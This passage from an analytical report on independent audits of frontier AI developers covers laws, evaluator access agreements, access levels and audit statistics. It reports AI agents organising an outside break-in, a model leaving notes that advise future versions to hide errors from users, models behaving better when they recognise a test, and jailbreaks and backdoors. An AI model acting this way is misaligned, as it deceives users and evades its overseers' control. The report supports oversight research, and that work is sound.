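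Two California bills addressed auditors directly, but neither would have created a general right to see a developer's records. SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits. A developer could have ignored the bill by never seeking a certificate. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it regulated the auditors rather than the companies they audit. Both bills belonged to a legislative session that finished its business on 31 August 2026, so a bill that had not passed by then would have to start again.

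The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is one of several proposals in Congress about advanced AI. DLA Piper also cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", as an example of lawmakers considering independent audits. Federal audit requirements for frontier developers were still proposals when Goyal and colleagues published their study of auditors' access on 25 November 2026.

### Investigators and courts

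The power to force a developer to hand over information belongs mostly to regulators, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits. This power comes from general law, so it does not depend on any AI statute.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which require documents, written answers or testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce them. Independent evaluators have no comparable power, and they will probably not see what the FTC collects because the agency keeps most such material confidential.

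California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", which he still has to prove. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can use discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other produce documents and answer questions under oath. They can also subpoena former employees, and a judge can punish a party that refuses to comply.

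Discovery may therefore reveal more about these incidents than California's AI safety law, SB 53, did. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. Its reporting requirement covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the attack began inside one. The European Commission did receive incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic under the EU AI Act, but found them incomplete.

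But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an audit because it comes after something has gone wrong, can take years, and covers only what the plaintiff alleges. Judges also often agree to keep trade secrets out of the public file. An AI evaluator would normally see the evidence only if one side hired it as an expert witness.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has no statutory right to demand a model, documents or answers. It has technical skills that many regulators lack, but its pre-release tests depend on developers' consent, and a company could stop cooperating without breaking any law on AI testing. The independent assessments in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also depend on developers' consent.

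### Whether access should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory access is that developers may refuse permission when they are short of time or fear what a test will show. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has said that hard competition puts some companies under pressure and creates a clear danger that they will release insufficiently tested products. A legal duty would put the same burden on every large developer, so careful developers would be at less of a disadvantage. Auditors could also add to the capacity of a regulator with only 40 people working on safety.

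The burden on developers is the weakest objection, at least for the largest companies. Charnock and colleagues accept that giving outsiders deeper access takes staff time, and that some developers may lack people who know how to set it up securely. They suggest a dedicated liaison and shared standards, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each test separately. They also argue that the benefits might outweigh the burden, since companies often volunteer for outside tests. That argument is weaker for compulsory access, because a company's choice to invite an evaluator on its own terms doesn't show that it would gain from one it could not refuse.

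A stronger objection is that the law may take effect before the standards it relies on are developed. The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those barely exist for AI safety, and without them an auditor may end up only checking that the right documents exist. Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour letting industry practices develop quickly alongside government oversight (Borak 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They have an interest in writing the rules, but they are right that practices are changing fast, and a statute that fixed today's tests in detail would soon be out of date. Illinois has avoided most of that problem by leaving the methods open and delaying the first audits until 2028. Auditors have a little over a year to agree on standards, and a reason to try because the law requires the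 audits.

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access could leak information about how to defeat a model's safeguards, or misuse a version of the model that has none. Keeping the model on the developer's own systems and letting evaluators examine it through a controlled interface would address much of the concern about stolen weights. It would do less to stop evaluators from revealing what they remember. Someone who has studied the safeguards at several companies could unintentionally pass on one firm's methods to another. Confidentiality agreements and limiting each person's access to what the task requires reduce that risk, but a law that sends the same few experts to every developer would increase it.

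## What auditors ask for and what developers have agreed to

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away, and in the EU the power to inspect a model belongs to the Commission. For now, evaluators who want inside access to a developer have to negotiate for it. Several have published their demands, which can be compared with the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026.

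### The evaluators' demands

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation. One condition is enough time, which under AEF-1 is often 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five for Astra. AEF-1 also gives evaluators a common way to describe the conditions they worked under. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises that its final report will use the standard to document those conditions. Readers who know AEF-1 can then see which conditions the developer failed to meet, even if the evaluation went ahead.

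AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general. Evaluators who want to work inside a company ask for much more, and they pressed harder after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators published an open letter in September 2026, and on 29 September Apollo Research called for embedded evaluators with "employee-equivalent access". It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

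METR followed in mid-October with proposals for two kinds of assessment. One would look for misaligned behaviour, with the aim of understanding the worst that a company's AI agents could plausibly do. The other would examine how well the company monitors them. According to Mother Jones and NDTV, METR asked developers for:

- access to code and computing infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools;
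- private interviews with staff;
- timely publication of the results;
- openness about limits on access and about redactions.

METR attached the word "ideally" to the first item, so it was describing a goal and may accept less.

An evaluator who asks for the same access as an employee doesn't have to list every document in advance, which is hard for someone who has never seen the company's files. But how much the evaluator can see then depends on which employee is meant. A salesperson at OpenAI presumably can't read the training code, and even a researcher may see only the projects they work on. METR addresses this by specifying an employee who studies similar questions.

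Developers also make demands of auditors. On 22 September, OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. It sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for how assessments should run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and the option to request redactions.

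The document defines a "safety claim" as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and says it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether staff kept to the case's conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting around restrictions. It also wants them to test how well its safeguards withstand attacks under realistic conditions.

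OpenAI starts mainly from claims the developer has written down, which limits the assessor's task and gives it a clear end. METR wants to search for problems nobody has written a claim about. The Hugging Face attack supports METR's approach, since it is hard to imagine a developer writing, in advance, the claim that its agents won't use an unapproved message board to organise a break-in. OpenAI seems to accept part of this, because it also asks assessors in its document to "identify risks we may have missed", which they can do only if they are allowed to look beyond the safety case.

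### The promises of September 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither defined a standard that an outsider could enforce, but Altman's phrase was close to what Apollo and METR would soon ask for.

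On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, they were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they agreed to independent evaluations. The one-page accord sets no terms for the reviews, such as what a reviewer may see, how long a review should last, or what happens if a company refuses a request. A company could arguably satisfy it with a week's visit from a firm of its choice.

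The difference between the pledge and the accord became important in November, when OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded evaluators and presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements could easily satisfy the accord and still fall well short of "employee-like access".

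### Four companies in one pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, came from an earlier and looser arrangement, the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their internal models and reported how quickly their AI capabilities were improving.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR called this a meaningful improvement, since earlier arrangements had required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

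The drawback was that participants could withdraw without the public knowing until they approved the release of their private information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether another one started and dropped out. If a company had left because METR found something alarming, the public would have learned neither what METR found nor that the company had left.

METR wrote that it accepted these terms because its work relies on strong relationships with companies, which affected both the silent exit and how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary editing, but the reluctance to challenge redactions is more worrying because readers cannot judge what the report lost.

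A company can find another evaluator more easily than an evaluator can find another company to assess. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite all this, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what a developer must disclose. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, a month after Amodei's essay. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes that access as broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic therefore specified which employees' access it was using as the comparison, and chose employees who do similar work to the evaluators.

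METR's staff may examine Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, meaning the design of a model's internal structure.

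The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Even a British company's auditor, who has statutory powers under the Companies Act, cannot demand privileged legal advice. Excluding architecture is harder to defend, because it may be both a trade secret and a safety matter. If a company adopted a design that let its models do more of their reasoning in a form people could not read, evaluators who rely on reading that reasoning would need to know. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, a person familiar with the negotiations identified this overlap between trade secrets and safety as a key sticking point between evaluators and developers.

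METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require some redactions.
- The third tier, where METR sits, adds employee-like access and has similar publication rights to the second.

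SecureBio is in the first tier. After a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Faculty is also working with Anthropic, which was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access.

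Infobae also reports that Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator of advanced models should have the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave as intended. The evaluator should also be financially and operationally independent of the company, have access to the models and to how the company trained them and how the safeguards work, and be free to publish. Anthropic's own first tier does not meet the last requirement, because SecureBio needs permission to publish. A company could reasonably start a new partner on a narrow task, but the public should not treat a first-tier review as equivalent to one done on METR's terms.

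Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people with employee-level access face an employee-level volume of documents and also have to design their own tests. Krell expects that much will go unreviewed.

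Krell sells security services and offered no measurements, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports him. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to get through the material. Six people working for longer can do more, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The six still have to choose what to read, and at a company this size the choice may affect their findings as much as their access does. Bank examiners also differ in that the regulator sends them and the bank can't ask them to leave.

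### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared protocols on issues such as scope, security and disputes, but the four evaluators do different jobs under different terms.

**Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they want to know whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

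Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, records of training runs that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and access to query checkpoints. This access is limited to agreed claims and to specific models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people.

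These limits affect some of the four claims more than others. A handful of training runs might be enough to show that some rewards encourage subversion. The third claim is that something has never happened, so one overlooked incident would refute it, and Apollo can check only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. If Apollo finds no attempts, it can conclude only that it found none in the records it saw. OpenAI also decides whether a request is technically infeasible, and Apollo may be unable to check whether that is true. Apollo's main protection is the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

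**METR** will examine one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It can sample checkpoints, as well as records of the model's behaviour in training and testing and of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Within the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities for studying the run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

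**Transluce** has the shortest pilot with a stated length, at six weeks from early December. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) in models late in training. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. They can also run some of their own tests.

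OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

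The committee is more detached than the staff whose work Transluce is reviewing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance, and no outside arbitrator can overrule the company. A British company's auditor also takes a refusal to the board, but can then qualify or withhold its opinion. Transluce has some similar leverage because it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to agree to sensible requests, but OpenAI can also request redactions, which could leave the published account less detailed than Transluce would like.

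**Goodfire** will use its tools for studying the inner workings of models to monitor OpenAI's training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call it an independent assessment when Goodfire is helping OpenAI fix the system it examines.

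The table compares the main agreements of 2026.

| Agreement | Team and period | What the evaluators may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One month, February to March | The most capable internal models; private information on how each company used and monitored AI | A company could leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Models, incidents and safety practices, with tools close to those of Anthropic's risk staff | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
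| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review, after a pilot | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code and training records | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI can withhold material on three grounds |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Checkpoints, behaviour records and monitoring records | First assessment covers one training run |
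| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected alignment tests and transcripts | OpenAI approves the team and decides on further requests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings | Model internals and training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Whether OpenAI met its pledge

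OpenAI did not give the evaluators what Altman promised. The clearest evidence comes from Transluce, which accepted the terms and wrote that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

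Mother Jones also criticized OpenAI for setting very different terms for each evaluator. Some variation makes sense, because someone reviewing a set of tests needs different records from someone studying a training run. But Transluce gets six weeks and Apollo gets four months. If their reports disagree, readers will have to work out how much of the disagreement comes from OpenAI's models and how much from what each team had time to see.

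Tomek Korbak was one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired. He had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, he argued that embedded auditors need the same access as employees, and that hiring them for one defined task would defeat the purpose. He said Altman had overpromised and that the company was now quietly backing away from the promise. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but his distinction between general access and a specific job fits the published terms of the pilots well.

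The dispute continued after the work began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the report is accurate, the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a verdict on several of its four claims. Apollo had described the pilot in November as an ambitious first step towards broader access, so it knew it was accepting less than it wanted. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since given it less than the agreement implied.

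In reply to its critics, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish best practices. Ahmad also defended the access, saying that the evaluators would get some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, but nobody has agreed a comparable standard for teams that work inside a company. That may explain some awkward details in a first agreement, but not why OpenAI chose a smaller scope than METR had proposed. OpenAI did not have to wait for a standard. METR had published detailed proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic had just given an evaluator tools on a par with those of its own risk staff.

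Some evidence supports the promise to deepen access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI missed the pledge but still welcomes the pilots, because the company ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners. A six-week trial is a sensible way to find problems with laptops, security and access to data. If access is no broader in the second round, the critics will look right.

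### Is voluntary access enough?

The case for relying on voluntary agreements is better than it was a year ago. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments done with developers from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so companies have kept cooperating for more than three years. The terms have also improved. METR once had to submit some reports for approval, but by the spring of 2026 it could publish an industry report without approval. By October, Anthropic had agreed to have METR's people inside the company with their own laptops, though no statute required it to.

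It isn't clear, though, that companies would have made these concessions without pressure. Reuters reported in the week of Anthropic's announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations only recently. By then, the Hugging Face attack had put both companies under public scrutiny. If embarrassment was a large part of why they made the concessions, access may shrink again when the public loses interest.

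Starting in 2023, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric, using their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Companies also did badly on third-party reporting, the commitment closest to outside checks.

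The study is limited as evidence about audits in two ways. Its scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, because a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would lose points. This matters especially for the security of weights, where companies have good reasons to keep details private. Also, the commitment on third-party reporting was about encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws, for example through rewards, so a company could fail it and still give METR generous access, or meet it and give METR little.

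The study still counts against relying on promises alone, largely regardless of the exact percentages. The commitments were public and the White House had backed them, but about the worst an outsider could do to a company that broke them was report its bad score. The 2026 accord has the same weakness, and compliance would be harder to score because the accord sets no terms for reviews. OpenAI's rank in the study is also a reason for caution, since it did best on the 2023 promises and critics accuse it of retreating from the pledge of September 2026.

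A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects more broadly that the public knows about the hacking failures at AI companies only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. This is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since Hugging Face's own security team noticed the suspicious activity. But Hugging Face could see only its own systems, and connecting the attack to a test inside OpenAI required OpenAI's records. A failure that never left OpenAI's network would have no outside victim to report it.

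Voluntary access is weakest when a company declines to give it. METR was able to assess models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), without the companies' involvement because anyone can download those models. Evaluators can't do this with a model that a developer keeps internal, so the developer can prevent an assessment by refusing them access. The terms negotiated at Anthropic or OpenAI don't change this for other developers.

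## How much access to the model a sound test needs

The agreements of autumn 2026 give evaluators different kinds of access to the models. Transluce can read a model's raw reasoning, METR can sample checkpoints from a training run, and Goodfire can study a model's inner workings. How much access an auditor needs depends mostly on what the auditor hopes to show.

Showing that a model can do something dangerous takes little access. If the model writes working attack code once, the transcript is enough evidence. Showing that a model can't do something dangerous is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out a false negative, a test that misses a real danger. The auditor may have asked the wrong questions, run too few tests, or met a refusal that a cleverer prompt would get past. Deeper access rules out some of these possibilities, and more time or computing power rules out others.

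### What each level adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why the level of access matters, using the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. These levels run roughly from shallow to deep, though a developer can grant a deep one and withhold a shallower one.

Black-box access means that the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about a system regardless of how the system works inside. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access. But testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues warn that they may miss jailbreaks,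 which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A black-box tester also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a question about a toxin gets no answer, the model may not know the answer, it may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its reply.

Grey-box access lets an auditor see some of a model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it calculates as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A black-box tester sees only the token the model picked. An auditor who can see the probabilities may find that a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a particular harmful reply, without sampling thousands of replies. This works best for a known reply to a known prompt and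 helps less with long tasks, where harm can come about in many ways.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of them. Charnock and colleagues note that the raw reasoning text can help an auditor tell a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses to use it or holds back.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. An auditor who can do this may bring out an ability that no prompt would, and so estimate more reliably the most the model could do, though the estimate still depends on the auditor's examples and skill. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the test also shows what customers could do to the model.

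Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Prompting it shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Auditors can instead remove refusals by fine-tuning, but this may damage the model, so a poor score afterwards could reflect either the damage or a lack of ability. A helpful-only model avoids this problem. Charnock and colleagues class access to it as black-box because the auditor still only sends prompts, although its answers may be far more sensitive than anything the public service gives.

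With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and change the model's weights and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). The auditor can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A program can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that break the safeguards. A model that withstands such a search warrants more confidence than one that has withstood only handwritten prompts. Activations may also reveal information that the model represents internally but never outputs.

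Someone with complete access to a finished model still has to guess how it came to behave as it does. An auditor can use checkpoints to find the stage of training at which a behaviour appeared, and the training data to look for its cause. The data can also show whether the model had already seen the test questions, in which case a high score means little. Casper and colleagues put training data, code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

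### Scales for access and for assurance

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on model access, information about the model and the length of the test. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The higher assurance levels concern the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

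| Level | Access to the model | Length of work | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusal training, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, probabilities and the filters' responses | At least 20 business days | Better-targeted tests of abilities and safeguards |
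| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate risk assessment |
| AAL-1 | Prompts and answers for several versions, raw reasoning, the raw scores behind the probabilities | A few weeks to a few months | Finds dangers that standard tests bring out; takes much on the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Partial view inside key systems, samples of training and testing logs | Months at least | Finds negligence and cherry-picked results; can miss concealment |
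| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Several years | Finds most concealment |
| AAL-4 | AAL-3 plus tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure | Continuous | Finds deliberate deception, even by a determined company |

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as "best practice" under the EU's Code of Practice and think developers could provide AL2 now. In January 2026, they believed no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights are not public.

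Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for each of the two highest levels. They consider those two infeasible for now, though possible in 2027 if heavy investment starts soon. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look like AAL-1. Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but that level also requires auditors to examine more of the company than the four agreed claims cover.

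Access labels mean little without a list of what they cover. Brundage and colleagues' lowest level includes the raw scores behind a model's probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the AL labels but moves raw reasoning text from AL1 to AL2. If an evaluator reports only "black-box access", readers can't tell whether anyone looked at the model's reasoning.

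### Time and computing power

Evaluators need enough time with a model as well as access to it. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually manage only basic prompting and existing benchmarks. They rarely have time to design a new test, rerun one that failed, or build the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Pressure to release quickly is one cause of short testing periods. Longer tests can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version that differs from the one the evaluators saw.

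The computing budget limits how many runs an evaluator can do. Suppose an AI agent does nothing harmful in 500 test tasks. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 500 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^500, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So at 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.6%. An agent that did a million such tasks a day at that rate would fail about 6,000 times daily.

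By what statisticians call the rule of three, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes ten minutes, that is 50,000 hours of agent time. To finish within 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, the evaluator would have to keep about 75 copies of the agent running day and night. Finishing in one week would take about 300 copies. At an assumed price of $2 a run, the runs would cost $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

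The evaluator also needs an automated grader to judge this many runs. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the evaluator needs about 600,000 clean runs to support the same claim. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, staff must check about 300 transcripts for every 300,000 runs. If one flagged run turns out to be a real failure, the evaluator needs about 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim.

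The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Extra runs reduce only the errors that come from chance, so even 300,000 runs would miss a backdoor triggered by one phrase if none of them included that phrase.

If the failure is one known reply, an auditor who can see the probabilities the model gives to possible replies may be able to skip most of the runs. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access as a partial remedy when a developer can't give auditors more time. But they doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another, because a backdoor is hard to find from outside the model even with the full training data.

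### Trading access for data

Developers have argued that outsiders can learn enough by testing a product. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues have since tested how well extra queries or computing power can make up for not seeing inside the model.

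Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as automated auditors on three audit tasks. For each task they varied how many of the model's layers the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

The fairness task used 1,650 small models that sort cases into two classes. The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the probe was reasonably large, extra queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without access to its layers.

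In the manipulation task, the probe was used to detect answers that the developer had swapped with those from similar inputs that had the opposite outcome. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Access beyond the yes-or-no answer was therefore essential in this task but far from enough, since the average was only about 0.69 even with every layer visible.

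For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four language models that anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe classified each reply as a lie or not. With only the text of the reply, it scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with only the text and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit by sharing activations from a single layer, without handing over the weights.

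These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on other types. On one type, in which a model picks a different answer from its usual one because the user wants to do harm, the probes for two of the three models tested did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the problem worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect signs that someone had instructed the model to lie, which are missing when a model lies for some other reason.

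The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input values each, and the language-model task covered a single goal and used benchmark transcripts. The study also didn't vary access to training data or weights. The charts that compare resources show the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes usually perform, though a better-designed probe might outperform them all. The researchers could measure the trade-offs only because they knew the right answers in advance, and a working auditor would not.

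### Whether deeper access changes the verdict

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, concerns models that recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo argues that evaluators must assume this always happens and distorts the result of any black-box test.

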